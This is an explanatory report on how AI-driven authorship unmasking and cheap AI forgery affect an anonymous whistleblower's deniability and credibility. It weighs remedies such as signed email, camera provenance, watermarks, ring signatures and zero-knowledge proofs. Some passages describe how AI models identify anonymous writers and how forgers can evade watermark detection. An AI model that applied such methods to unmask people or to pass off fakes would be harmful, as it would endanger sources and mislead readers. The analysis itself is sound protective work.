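The evidence of these operations came from burglars, from crowds who occupied offices, and from a company reading its customer's chats. Nobody uncovered any of them by proving that a letter was a forgery. The three organisations running the operations had all kept detailed records and lost control of some of them. A more careful organisation, or one that ran its own AI models and never sent its paperwork to an American company, would probably not appear in this history.

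The known operations make exposure look more likely than it is. It is harder to tell whether they overstate or understate the harm. Officials exaggerate their successes to superiors, which makes these operations look more effective than they were. But the most successful forgeries are the ones nobody questioned. If a group broke up in 1969 because of a forged letter that its members still think one of them wrote, historians would record an ordinary quarrel.

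Even the best-documented case, COINTELPRO, has an incomplete record. When the FBI searched its field offices' COINTELPRO files, it found five operations that an earlier Justice Department inquiry had missed. The US Senate Select Committee also identified three similar actions that took place after the programme officially ended, one of which the FBI had not disclosed. Looking for others would have meant searching more than 500,000 case files one by one.

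## Who gains deniability and who loses it when both happen at once?

Someone has deniability if they can deny an act or statement and nobody can refute them with evidence that other people accept. Deniability therefore depends on whom they have to convince. If the pump company accused the engineer of being Kestrel, a judge might find the evidence too thin, while a manager drawing up a redundancy list might find it sufficient. Easy forgery and unmasking affect the deniability of Kestrel, the officials Kestrel criticises, the colleagues the company wrongly suspects, and the company itself.

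### What each party can deny

Until recently the engineer could mostly rely on nobody asking. Once an AI system has produced a name, the engineer has to answer, and for people who publish a lot, "I'm not Kestrel" is becoming harder to sustain. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models could identify a writer from a single piece of writing, with no web access and no list of candidates. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 correctly identified who wrote 55 percent of about 15,000 anonymous peer reviews that a machine-learning conference had collected in 2020 and never published. When its stated confidence was 25 percent or more, it was right 87 percent of the time. The reviewers had been anonymous from the start, and the researchers could check the model's answers against the real names, which the ETH Zurich team could not do in its most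 realistic test.

The models did well only with people whose writing they had probably seen in training. Another Anthropic model, Opus 5.5, was tested on 91 stories by unfamiliar writers and identified none of the writers. An engineer with a few conference talks could still deny a chatbot's guess fairly convincingly, but a prolific blogger would struggle to.

The engineer could also claim that somebody had used AI to imitate them, but the best AI models are now good at recognising AI-written text. In tests by Desai and colleagues, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon recognised 97 percent of texts written entirely by AI and wrongly flagged only one of 9,687 texts by people. If the engineer typed Kestrel's posts unaided, the company could run them through such a model and reject the excuse. Text that a person drafts and AI then rewrites is harder to classify, and a forger who tried to avoid detection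 might succeed more often. The model also couldn't rule out that a colleague had imitated the engineer by hand.

The accused official is in a better position. Experiments have shown that politicians can gain support by calling genuine evidence fake, and officials can benefit even when nobody with authority believes them. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) gives the example of a commander before the International Criminal Court who faces a video of himself giving an unlawful order and says that somebody cloned his voice. The judges may reject this, but the claim can still delay the trial, force both sides to pay for experts, reduce the weight of the recording and give his supporters something to repeat. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), a study of Sudan, describes people rejecting true material as deepfakes without any official prompting them, and attributes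 this mainly to their wish to avoid unwelcome conclusions.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) expresses the official's advantage as the probability that a recording with no checkable signature is fake even though it has passed a detector. Suppose there are 900 genuine recordings and 100 fakes, and the detector flags half the fakes and 5 percent of the genuine ones. About 6 percent of the recordings that pass are fake. If broadcasters, police forces and companies then start signing their own recordings, and 800 of the genuine ones carry signatures, about 34 percent of the unsigned recordings that pass are fake, although the number of fakes hasn't changed. An official's own camera crew can sign what it films, but someone filming secretly usually can't do so safely, so their footage becomes easier to deny.

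A colleague whom the company wrongly names as Kestrel can truthfully deny it, but the real Kestrel would say the same thing. A bare denial therefore has a likelihood ratio of about one and should hardly change anybody's mind. The colleague needs independent evidence, such as an alibi, and could also show the manager how easily people can fake evidence like that used against them. *Real-World Deniability in Messaging* (Collins, Colombo and Huguenin-Dumittan, 2025) describes an experiment, *Is Cryptographic Deniability Sufficient?*, in which Americans acted as jurors in a politician's bribery trial. The main evidence was a screenshot of a chat on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. When the defence simply said that the screenshot was fake, 71 percent voted to convict. When cryptographers explained that the messages proved nothing, or the jurors learned of a tool for editing chats, at most 26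 percent did. The same demonstration would help a politician who had taken the bribe as much as an innocent one.

If false unmaskings became common, the public might learn to ignore unmaskings. Mungan (2017), in *Wrongful Convictions, Deterrence, and Stigma Dilution*, similarly argues that criminal records carry less stigma when courts often convict innocent people. Public disbelief would help the colleague's reputation but would not necessarily protect their job.

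The company can deny having looked for Kestrel. It can paste the posts into a chatbot, get a name, and dismiss the engineer months later in a reorganisation. If somebody then leaked a manager's message giving the real reason, the company could call it a forgery. The FBI and the Stasi relied on their victims being unable to prove who was behind an anonymous letter. A company that retaliates today could rely on the same lack of proof, and also cast doubt on any proof that came out.

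### Adding up the risks

The earlier calculation of whether the engineer should post compared the benefit of getting the reports out with the risk of dismissal. It left out whether anybody would believe the reports. A slightly fuller rule is that a person speaks if

chance of being believed × value of the result > chance of being identified × penalty

Suppose the engineer values getting the pumps fixed at 3 and being dismissed at −10. These numbers and the probabilities in the table are illustrative.

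| Situation | Chance of being believed | Chance of being identified | Benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before either change | 0.6 | 0.05 | +1.3 |
| Cheap forgery only | 0.3 | 0.05 | +0.4 |
| Cheap unmasking only | 0.6 | 0.4 | −2.2 |
| Both | 0.3 | 0.4 | −3.1 |

Forgery alone makes posting less attractive, but the engineer still posts. Unmasking alone keeps the engineer silent. It does more harm than forgery here because the engineer cares more about keeping the job than about fixing the pumps. A retired engineer, with a penalty of perhaps 1, would still gain 0.5 by posting after both changes. If many people are in the engineer's position, the remaining critics will mostly be those with little to lose, and they may know less about what is happening inside the company now.

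In this model the two effects simply add up, but together they can silence someone whom neither would silence alone. Suppose unmasking raises the chance of identification only to 0.1. If belief stays at 0.6, the engineer's figure is +0.8. With easy forgery alone it is +0.4, as in the table, and with both changes it is −0.1. A study that measured only one of the changes might conclude that it did no harm.

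The model treats belief and identification as separate, but they affect each other. Details that convince readers can also help the company find the source. Even a successful report can expose its author, because the company learns from the regulator's visit that somebody talked. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014), in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing*, analysed this problem for an authority that relies on informants whom the wrongdoer can threaten. If the authority always acts on reports, the wrongdoer can tell who reported and target threats accordingly, and people stop reporting. The authority therefore has to make its actions less revealing by sometimes not acting on a complaint and sometimes acting without one.

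### Punishing people who said nothing

So far, the engineer has risked nothing by staying silent. If the company sometimes dismisses the wrong person, silence is risky too, and only the added risk from speaking deters the engineer. This is a standard idea in the economics of law enforcement. Lando (2004), in *Does Wrongful Conviction Lower Deterrence?*, quotes the American judge Richard Posner's version, in which deterrence depends on the difference between the punishment people expect if they commit a crime and the punishment they expect if they don't. If a company dismissed people at random, the threat of dismissal would give nobody a reason to keep quiet.

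Lando thinks Posner's argument covers only some mistakes. If a speed camera misreads speeds, it sometimes fines drivers who kept to the limit, so drivers gain less by obeying the limit. If it misreads number plates, drivers can be fined for somebody else's speeding whether or not they speed themselves, so the risk doesn't change what they gain by obeying the limit. Most unmasking errors resemble the misread number plate, since the company can blame an engineer for Kestrel's posts whether or not that engineer also criticises it under another name.

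Garoupa and Rizzolli (2012), in *Wrongful Convictions Do Lower Deterrence*, argue that when a court convicts the wrong person, the real offender usually escapes. In their example, a 50 percent chance of a $50 fine deters anyone who would gain less than $25 from the crime. If mistaken identity reduces the chance of punishing the real offender to 40 percent, the same fine deters only people who would gain less than $20.

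Mistakes narrow the gap in job risk for a simpler reason, which is that a company can dismiss somebody only once. Suppose an engineer who posts has a 40 percent chance of dismissal for it, and everyone has a separate 5 percent chance of dismissal for posts they didn't write. An engineer who stays silent then has a 5 percent risk and one who posts has a 43 percent risk, so the gap is 38 points instead of 40. In the bottom row of the table, that improves the result from −3.1 to −2.9. The critic still stays quiet, and people who never posted anything now risk dismissal too.

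An innocent employee would face a 5 percent risk of being wrongly named only if the company acted on many weak matches. The risk from a single leak is much smaller. If 60 people could have opened the reports and there's a 10 percent chance that the company names the wrong person, the average innocent suspect has a risk of about one in 600. *The Effect of Type-1 Error on Deterrence* (2015) argues more generally that such risks are spread over so many innocent people that they should barely affect anyone's behaviour. But the average is misleading here, because most of the risk falls on the few colleagues who work with the engineer and write about the same things.

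Obidzinski and Oytana (2019) point out that each offence increases the number of innocent people whom courts can expect to punish by mistake, a harm that the offender has no reason to consider. Criticism isn't a crime, but a conscientious engineer might well consider the colleagues who could be wrongly blamed for an anonymous post, which is another reason not to post.

Mistakes about what somebody said have different effects from mistakes about who said it. Lando explains that when police measure speed inaccurately, drivers may keep well below the limit to be safe. If a company's software can't reliably tell a technical complaint from disloyalty, its staff can similarly protect themselves by not discussing medical devices online at all. So false accusations would do little to embolden a determined critic, but they might silence people with only mild things to say.

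### Can the critic call it a forgery?

One hopeful argument is that the two technologies partly cancel each other out. If anyone can fake a post in the engineer's style, the engineer can say that Kestrel's posts are fake, and unmasking becomes less convincing.

In the model, this reduces the penalty in proportion to how often the denial works. With both changes in the table, the denial would have to work more than 77 percent of the time for speaking to be worthwhile. As a rough guide, a plain denial failed with 71 percent of the mock jurors, which would leave the engineer at −1.9. Even after the explanation or the editing tool, it failed with up to 26 percent, which gives about −0.1. A manager who ignores denials leaves the engineer at the full −3.1. A bribery trial is a poor stand-in for an employment dispute, so these figures show only how much the result depends on who is judging.

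Real courts have been less receptive than the mock jurors. Collins and colleagues read 341 Swiss criminal decisions that mentioned WhatsApp and found 140 that used its chats as evidence. People disputed the messages in two of them, and the judges accepted the messages both times. One woman said the messages could have been altered, and the court found this so unconvincing that it refused to have the phones examined. In the other case, a man said somebody had posed as him from a new number, and the judges thought the scheme too Machiavellian to be likely. AI makes such schemes easier, so the judges' reasoning is now weaker. In a third case, the court treated the disappearance of messages from a man's phone as a further sign of guilt. Yadav, Gosain and Seamons (2023) did a similar study of 228 American cases and found no court that had rejected WhatsApp messages because someone could in theory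 have forged them.

Leiken and Park (2025), in *On the Credibility of Deniable Communication in Court*, think courts are right not to exclude evidence merely because it could be forged. Witnesses can lie and people can fake letters, so excluding everything forgeable would leave a court with almost nothing to consider. They say a challenger needs a specific reason to doubt a particular item. Alger Hiss, a former American official whom prosecutors accused of lying about his contacts with a Soviet spy, insisted that the typed evidence against him was forged. Experts disagreed, the court let the jury decide, and his conviction stood.

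Courts therefore protect the engineer more through their procedures than through doubt about forgery. The company would have to show its evidence, and the engineer could question whoever produced it and present an alibi. These procedures can help a lot, as they did when ICE critics went to court and the government withdrew its subpoenas.

Employers deciding whose contract to renew, visa officers reading applicants' old posts and secret police don't have to follow those procedures. They can act on suspicion, often without telling the person what it is. Leiken and Park observe that someone trying to force the truth out of a person will pay little attention to the theoretical possibility of forgery if they have other reasons to believe what they've found. The Stasi preferred harassment to trials partly because harassment never required it to defend its accusations. But nobody seems to have tested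 how managers or visa officers react to "that post was faked", so this half of the argument rests on history and the rules they work under.

If it's right, doubt mostly helps the powerful. A minister accused of taking bribes has to answer to judges, journalists and voters, who usually want proof, and each convincing fake makes proof harder to supply. The official who leaked the story may have to answer only to the minister's staff, who may not need proof. If the engineer said that somebody forged Kestrel's posts, the company could also say that the same person forged the test reports.

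The best evidence against this gloomy view comes from *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, in which Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues surveyed workers at a Bangladeshi garment manufacturer by telephone about harassment. Some workers answered ordinary questions. For others, the survey automatically recorded a random share of answers as complaints, whatever the worker had said, so that nobody who saw a complaint could be sure the worker had made it. The sample was 2,245 workers, divided among nine versions of the survey (J-PAL, *A Safer Monitoring Tool to Help Workers Report Harassment in Bangladesh*). The automatic complaints increased reports of physical harassment by 290 percent, from 1.5 percent of workers to about 5.9 percent, reports of sexual harassment by 271 percent, and reports of threats by 45 percent.

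These workers feared supervisors who didn't need proof to punish them, yet deniability still made them much more willing to speak. An example shows why it may have helped. Suppose that six workers in 100 complain and the survey also records a complaint for one in five of the others. It then records about 25 complaints, only six of them real. A supervisor who retaliated against all 25 would mostly be punishing people who hadn't complained, and would find that hard to hide.

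Kestrel's engineer can't get the same protection by claiming forgery. The survey's designers decided in advance how many false complaints to add, and everyone could know about them. An engineer who claims forgery after the company has found a match is asking the manager to believe in one improbable forger. The claim would be more believable if dozens of fake accounts really did imitate the company's engineers, but they would also bury Kestrel's genuine reports. The survey avoids this because its designers can subtract the known number of false complaints from the total, which a reader of anonymous posts can't do.

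### Messages designed to be deniable

Cryptographers began building deniability into messaging long before AI could produce convincing forgeries. In off-the-record messaging, two people, Alice and Bob, share a secret key. Alice's software combines each message with the key to produce a short tag, and Bob's software checks it. Only Alice and Bob have the key, so if Bob didn't write the message, Alice must have. But Bob could have produced the same tag himself, so he can't use it to prove to anyone else that Alice wrote the message. Signal and WhatsApp use related methods.

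This removes only one kind of proof. Collins and colleagues point out that Signal's server normally checks who sent a message before passing it on. A message on Bob's phone that appears to be from Alice therefore almost certainly is, unless Bob knows how to alter the app's stored data, and most people don't. They propose that Signal let all users edit any message on their own phones, including received ones, so that Alice's denial would be believable whatever Bob's skills.

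Deniable messaging could hurt people who receive threats and need to prove who sent them. In a survey of 664 Americans, Yadav and colleagues found that about 60 percent wanted only messages whose authorship somebody could prove, and 12.7 percent wanted only deniable ones. Having the software can also look suspicious if few people use it, so *Wink* (2022), a design for deniable messaging, assumes that it is on everyone's phone.

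People in danger may see deniability differently. Activists in the Sudanese revolution told researchers that they had planted decoy messages on their phones in case of arrest. They evidently thought the decoys would help, though this doesn't show that the police were fooled. Collins and colleagues suggest that such people may really need anonymity, which AI is now eroding.

### The dispute over signed email

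Email providers have accidentally done the opposite. They adopted DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) because spammers were sending messages that seemed to come from somebody's bank or best friend. The sender's mail server signs each outgoing message with a secret key, and the receiving server uses a matching published key to check that nobody has faked or altered the message. The check needs to work for only a few hours, but the signature stays in the mailbox for years, and people archive the old public keys. Anyone who later steals or leaks the message can therefore prove that the text is genuine.

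Journalists have found DKIM useful for authenticating emails. WikiLeaks published DKIM results with the emails stolen in 2016 from John Podesta, who ran Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign. ProPublica used DKIM in 2017 to confirm emails that President Trump's lawyer Marc Kasowitz had sent to a critic, and the Associated Press used it in 2018 on leaked emails connecting a Russian lawyer to Donald Trump Jr.

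In *Ok Google* (2020), Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, asked Google to change its email signing keys every few weeks and publish the old secret ones. Anyone could then sign a fake email from the past, so a signature on an old email would no longer prove that the email was real. Spam filters would work as before, because they check messages on arrival. Green argued that customers had never asked for permanent proof of everything they wrote, and that such proof rewards thieves and blackmailers. Some people who run their own mail servers already change and publish their keys this way. diziet (2023), in *DKIM*, released a free program that does it automatically.

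One objection is that published keys would also have helped Kasowitz and other people with something to hide. Green answers that the public has so far seen mostly leaks that many people approved of, and that a tool that rewards theft will eventually harm innocent people. Both arguments are stronger now than in 2020, because a forger with AI can produce ten years of believable correspondence in an afternoon. That makes a signature more useful both to a reporter checking a leak and to a blackmailer.

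Signed email is unusually valuable to someone like Kestrel because it can make them more likely to be believed without making them much easier to identify. Suppose a company manager emailed an outside laboratory about the faulty pumps. A reporter could check the signature without knowing who had passed the message on. The signature usually covers the address line too, so the message would point to its recipient if it had been sent to one person, but not if it had been sent to forty.

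How much Green's proposal would harm such a source depends on timing. Publishing a key casts doubt only on copies that surface afterwards. An email stays provable if, before then, it reached a newspaper or somebody lodged its digital fingerprint with a public timestamping service. Green regards timestamping as a minor loophole, since most stolen email comes from old archives. A source who planned ahead could use it, but somebody who found an incriminating email from three years earlier could not.

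*KeyForge*, by Specter, Park and Green, goes further and proposes a system that would make signatures forgeable about 15 minutes after sending, leaving a source almost no time to leak a message reporters could verify. A delay of several years would let reporters verify recent misconduct and still protect people from thieves who steal decades of old mail. But it would also leave people open to blackmail over recent private messages, and nobody seems to have counted how often signed leaks expose wrongdoing compared with how often they help extortionists.

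## Can a source stay anonymous and still be believed?

At the start of January 2026 a new Reddit account called Trowaway_whistleblow posted an apparent confession. The writer claimed to be a software engineer about to leave a food-delivery company, and said the company gave its drivers a "desperation score" and stopped offering well-paid orders to those its software marked as desperate. The post received 86,000 upvotes, and a screenshot of it drew more than 36 million views on X. Uber Eats and DoorDash both denied that it described them. Pringle (2026) reported that DoorDash's chief executive said he would fire anyone who thought such a practice acceptable.

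*Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit* describes how Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, asked the poster for proof. The poster sent a photograph of an Uber Eats staff badge and, the next morning, an 18-page technical report full of charts and formulas, with "Confidential" on every page. The report fooled Newton at first. But it supported every claim in the post, including some that had nothing to do with the report's subject, and the poster couldn't suggest any colleague who might explain it.

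Newton then uploaded the badge to Gemini, Google's chatbot, which found SynthID, an invisible mark that Google puts into images its AI produces. When Newton asked for a name and a LinkedIn profile, the poster said goodbye and deleted the account they had been using to talk. A former engineer at a ride-hailing company also pointed out mistakes in the report. Engadget's *Viral Reddit post critical of food delivery apps may have been AI-generated* reported that The Verge had also received a badge that appeared to be AI-generated. Jones (2026) noted in *AI-generated Reddit post shows challenges in detecting fact from fiction* that some news outlets had already lent the claims credibility by then.

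A genuine source would have done much of what this hoaxer did, so that behaviour doesn't help a reporter tell the two apart. Kestrel, the engineer who leaked the insulin pump reports, also opened a new account, and would also hide the name on a badge and refuse to give a name or point to colleagues. The hoaxer was caught because of a careless choice of image generator and because Newton knew somebody who understood the industry. Newton writes that he would once have trusted such a report largely because it would have taken so long to make. Kestrel needs other evidence that a forger can't easily copy and that doesn't lead back to the engineer.

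### Signing a picture as the camera takes it

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes the main standard for provenance, meaning a checkable record of where a file came from and how it was changed. A camera that follows the standard contains a secret key. When somebody takes a photograph, the camera computes a short fingerprint of the image, signs it with the key and stores the signature in the file. Anyone can recompute the fingerprint and check the signature against a matching public key. Changing a single pixel changes the fingerprint, so the check fails. Editing software that follows the standard adds its own signed entry for each change.

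Adoption of the standard is growing but uneven. Google has built it into its Pixel phones, and OpenAI and TikTok also use it (Gregory, 2026, *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*). As of December 2026, Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* covers still images but not video. Apple announced its own system for the iPhone 18 Pro in September 2026.

The record is easy to lose, because screenshots don't carry it and many websites discard it when they compress uploads. It also isn't secure enough yet to settle a dispute. In August 2026, Buchanan published an AI-generated picture that carried a valid signature from a phone's camera (*C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality*, 2026). *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) calls C2PA a promising idea that nobody should yet rely on for journalism or legal evidence.

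Even a perfect camera signature would do little to authenticate Kestrel's six pages. It would show that a real camera had photographed a sheet of paper, but the sheet could still be forged. Sony's cameras can check that the subject was three-dimensional and not a picture on a screen, which doesn't help with documents because genuine ones are flat too. Signing would be more useful if the engineer photographed a pump on a test bench delivering the wrong dose.

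A signature can also lead back to the person who made the recording. In an August 2026 article for the technology site Techdirt, Masnick retells a scenario from *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*, by the human rights group WITNESS. A documentary filmmaker uses editing software that follows the standard because her distributors require it, and she entered her name, email address and country when she installed it. She later wants to pass footage of corporate wrongdoing to reporters anonymously. WITNESS supports provenance records in general and helped develop some of the rules for them.

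Apple's design avoids much of this problem. Each camera sensor makes its own key in the factory. When the user turns on a special mode, the sensor signs the raw image and the phone keeps the result as a "digital negative". If the owner decides to publish, Apple's servers check the sensor's signature and replace it with Apple's own, which is the same for every phone. A reader learns that an iPhone took the picture, and roughly when, but not whose iPhone it was.

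Sources would still need to be careful with it. The negative stays on the phone until the owner has it processed, and for up to 30 days afterwards, so anyone who seized the phone in that time could match it to the published picture. The signed version also shows everything the sensor captured, so if the engineer edits a reflection of their own face out of the ordinary copy, the face is still in the signed one. Apple can revoke every image from a suspicious sensor, which requires some way of linking those images, and a source would want to know who can link them.

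Paquin (2026), in *Privacy for C2PA signers*, considers a photographer who documents human rights abuses for a news agency. The photographer wants readers to know that the agency vouches for the pictures. The agency doesn't want to be able to tell which photographer took them, because a court could then force it to reveal the name. Paquin describes several ways to arrange this, from lasting pseudonyms to complete anonymity.

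### Marking what AI makes

Watermarks like SynthID mark the fakes instead. A model hides a faint pattern in an image's pixels or a text's wording, and a detector looks for it. Finding the pattern is strong evidence that AI was involved, but failing to find it means very little because the forger may have used a model that doesn't add one.

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required such marks since 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *AI-generated label becomes mandatory in the EU* (2026). Companies that provide generative AI must make sure software can recognise the text, images, audio and video it produces as artificial. People who use these systems in their work must disclose any deepfake they publish, as Daws (2026) explains in *EU AI Act Article 50 transparency rules enter force*. The EU has delayed penalties under the Act's rules for high-risk systems but has not delayed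 the Article 50 rules, according to Fadilpašić (2026) in *Celebrating the AI Act delay?*. Article 50 does not require cameras to sign genuine photographs.

The rules should catch more hoaxers like the one on Reddit, who used a mainstream product and didn't try to hide it, but they will do less about a determined forger who runs an open model at home and leaves out the mark.

Watermarks could also hurt genuine sources. Gemini's answer to Newton was that Google AI had generated or *edited* most or all of the badge. An honest source who used a Google tool to blur the name on a real badge might get the same answer. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also set out how it will mark text that Claude writes. If the engineer asked Claude to rewrite Kestrel's posts to disguise their style, the company could run them through a detector and truthfully announce that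 AI had written them. Masnick similarly objects that a label meaning only "some AI was used" treats people who write in a second language or have a disability like forgers.

### One of sixty, but which one?

*How to Leak a Secret* (2001), by the cryptographers Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Yael Tauman, describes a cabinet member who wants to tell a journalist about the prime minister's misbehaviour. The journalist must be sure that the story comes from somebody in the cabinet, and the cabinet member must stay anonymous, even to the journalist. Their solution, the ring signature, proves that one person on a list signed a message without showing which.

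Everyone on the list needs a pair of keys. With Ana's public key, anybody can scramble a number, but only Ana can unscramble it, using her private key. Suppose the list has three people, Ana, Ben and Chloe, and Ben is the source. This simplified version uses three-digit numbers:

1. Ben computes a fingerprint of his message, which comes out as 640. For the signature to be valid, the three scrambled numbers must add up to something ending in 640.
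2. He picks a random number for Ana, 217, and one for Chloe, 058. He scrambles them with their public keys and gets 385 and 902, which add up to 1,287.
3. He therefore needs his own scrambled number to be 353, because 1,287 plus 353 is 1,640.
4. He uses his private key to find the number that scrambles to 353, which is 771.
5. He publishes the message with the numbers 217, 771 and 058.

A reader scrambles the three numbers with the three public keys, adds up the results and gets 1,640, so the signature is valid. An outsider couldn't have made it, because reaching a chosen total means unscrambling at least one number. But nothing distinguishes Ben's 771 from the other two numbers. Ana could have produced the same signature by picking 771 and 058 at random and working out 217 with her own key. The real scheme uses very large numbers and replaces the addition with a chain of encryption steps,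 because in a long list an outsider could find numbers that happen to add up.

The source needs only Ana's and Chloe's public keys, so they don't have to agree to this or even know about it. This is convenient for Kestrel but rather unfair to the other 59 people who could have opened the pump reports, who are publicly listed as suspects and can't prove that they didn't sign.

A ring signature helps readers by ruling out outsiders. Suppose that of 100 anonymous leaks about medical companies, 20 are genuine and 80 are fake, and that outsiders made 76 of the fakes and resentful employees made four. Without other evidence, a reader should think a leak 20 percent likely to be genuine. If all the insiders sign and no outsider can, 24 leaks are signed, and 20 of those, or 83 percent, are genuine. The improvement depends on outsiders making most of the fakes, because the signature doesn't show that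 an insider is telling the truth.

The practical obstacle is that most people have no key that a stranger could look up, although programmers often publish theirs on code-sharing sites and some employers issue keys for signing email. If only six of the 60 engineers have published keys, Kestrel's ring is limited to six people.

Ring signatures also hide only the signer, not the style and facts in the message. Suppose this engineer would be 100 times as likely as anyone else on the list to use the phrasing in Kestrel's post. With 60 people on the list, the odds that the engineer wrote it are 100 to 59, or 63 percent. Listing all 3,000 employees would lower that to about 3 percent for a stranger, but the company knows who could open the reports and will cut the list back to those 60. The signature also confirms to the company that it is searching the right group, when it might otherwise have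 suspected an outside auditor.

Readers can't tell whether two ring signatures come from the same person, so a lasting pseudonym needs more than a basic ring signature. Linkable ring signatures, which other cryptographers developed later, add a tag that stays the same whenever one person signs with the same list. Readers could then follow Kestrel from post to post. But the company could order all 60 engineers to sign a test message with that list and see whose tag matched Kestrel's.

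### Quoting an email without showing it

A ring signature provides evidence about the source, but Kestrel's readers mostly want to know whether the documents are genuine. Company email usually carries a DKIM signature, which can help authenticate it, but the address line may identify the source. A zero-knowledge proof lets the source show that a signed email contains a particular sentence while keeping everything else hidden.

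It is possible to prove something without revealing it. The usual illustration involves a colour-blind friend and two balls, one red and one green, that look identical to him. He holds them behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again, and you tell him whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, you could only guess, and the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row would be less than one in a million. After 20 correct answers he is sure that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is red.

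Modern zero-knowledge proofs can show that a whole computer program ran correctly without revealing its secret input. ZK Email, an open-source project, applies them to DKIM email signatures. Its software runs on the source's own computer and takes the complete email as the secret input. It checks the company's signature, finds the sentence the source wants to publish, and produces a short proof that both steps worked. Readers see the company's domain, the sentence and the proof, but not the recipient or the rest of the email.

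This is the most promising cryptographic remedy for Kestrel because the evidence comes from the company itself, but it has several weaknesses.

- There has to be a signed email that contains the damaging information. Reports that never left a shared drive have no signature.
- A server signs whatever an employee sends. An engineer could type a false report into an email to themselves and get a valid signature, so readers need to know that a manager or the laboratory sent it, and not just somebody at the company.
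- Selective quotation can mislead. "The pump delivers the wrong dose" might come from a longer sentence beginning "We found no evidence that".
- The company can look up who received the message. If it suspected a leak, it could also have sent each person a slightly different wording, so that the published sentence would identify the copy.

And a proof made after the company had published its old signing keys, as Matthew Green wants Google to do, would be worth nothing.

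### Proving there is a person there

Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues proposed a different kind of proof in *Personhood Credentials* (2024). An issuer, perhaps a government office, checks that someone is a real person who doesn't already have a credential, and gives them one. The person's phone can then prove to a website that it holds a valid credential without revealing which one. The website receives a pseudonym that stays the same on that site but differs on every other, so its operators can ban someone permanently without knowing who they are, and two websites can't match their pseudonyms to the same person.

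World, a company that Sam Altman co-founded, issues a similar credential after scanning people's irises. Either way, the issuer decides who gets a credential, and a government could refuse one to a dissident or leave out people without identity documents. People can also sell or lend their credentials.

These credentials would mainly protect Kestrel from being drowned out. If the company or a prankster opened 500 accounts to post contradictory fake reports, a forum could stop them by using the credentials to limit each person to one account. The credentials would hardly affect whether anyone believed Kestrel's reports, since the food-delivery hoaxer was presumably a person and would have qualified for one too.

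### Is the mathematics still safe?

All of these signatures and proofs depend on nobody being able to work out a private key from a public one. In 2026, AI gave people reasons to worry that this might not hold.

In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a signature scheme under review by the US standards agency NIST. According to CyberScoop, the attack halves the scheme's effective key strength. HAWK was only a candidate, so no system in use was affected.

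On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) told the operators of US national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers. Three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said there was no immediate threat to the public and that NIST's post-quantum standards were unaffected, but they haven't said which methods are weak or how the attacks work.

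Outside experts have had to guess which methods are affected. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred from the methods the agency told operators to look for that 256-bit elliptic curves, a very common basis for signatures, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. He thinks RSA, an older method, might be adequate for now. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the agency's earlier guidance had already preferred the same alternatives. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes a post by Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and had been briefed, advising people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected.

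If Valsorda is right, the damage would be uneven. C2PA allows both RSA signatures and signatures on 256-bit curves. Most DKIM signatures use RSA, so signed email would remain secure for now. Many zero-knowledge systems, including the one ZK Email was built on, use pairing-based cryptography, which is on the NSA's list. Gregory, writing before the December news, said Apple designed the final signature on its pictures to last for decades.

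Breaking a signature scheme lets people forge signatures, but it doesn't always expose who signed. With the 2001 ring signature, Ben's three numbers are equally likely to have come from Ana or Chloe, so no amount of computing power can recover who made them. Years later a forger might be able to fake such signatures, and old ones would then lose their value as evidence unless somebody had timestamped them, but Ben would still be hidden. Linkable signatures are riskier for the signer, because anyone who could derive the private keys could recompute each person's tag and see whose matched.

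For most sources, the bigger risk is the connection they used to send their files. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted traffic to read later, and Valsorda thinks connections without post-quantum protection may become readable much sooner than people expected. An engineer who uploads documents over such a connection today might be identified in a few years.

Rumours can do harm before any attack does. According to Sabin (2026), in *AI's growing "cry wolf" problem strikes again*, the cryptocurrency market lost about $200 billion in a day during the scare, and much of the damage was done before Anthropic and OpenAI issued their joint statement. A company wanting to disown a signed email could now say that everyone knows these signatures can be faked, and few readers could judge whether that was true.

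### Letting somebody else do the checking

People have long solved Kestrel's problem by telling one trustworthy person who they are. A reporter who meets the engineer can look at a real badge, ask questions that only an insider could answer and find a second source. The newspaper then puts its reputation behind the story, so readers don't have to judge the documents themselves.

Dozens of newsrooms run SecureDrop, a submission system maintained by the Freedom of the Press Foundation. Sources reach it through the Tor network, which hides where they are connecting from, so the newsroom has no internet address to hand over. Each source gets a random code phrase instead of an account, and journalists open the files on a computer that never goes online. But the system doesn't help a reporter decide whether a file is real. The food-delivery hoaxer could have used it, and Alexios Mantzarlis, who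 writes a newsletter on digital deception, told Newton that such hoaxes use up the time reporters need for genuine leads.

Checking a document can itself expose the source. In 2017 Reality Winner, an NSA contractor, mailed a classified report on Russian hacking to The Intercept. A reporter showed a copy to the government to check that it was authentic. Investigators saw creases suggesting that someone had printed it and carried it out by hand. They found that six people had printed the report and that one of them, Winner, had emailed The Intercept from a work computer. She was sentenced to more than five years in prison. If a reporter sent Kestrel's six pages to the company for comment, the company could look for similar clues. It's safer to describe what the pages say and ask whether it is true.

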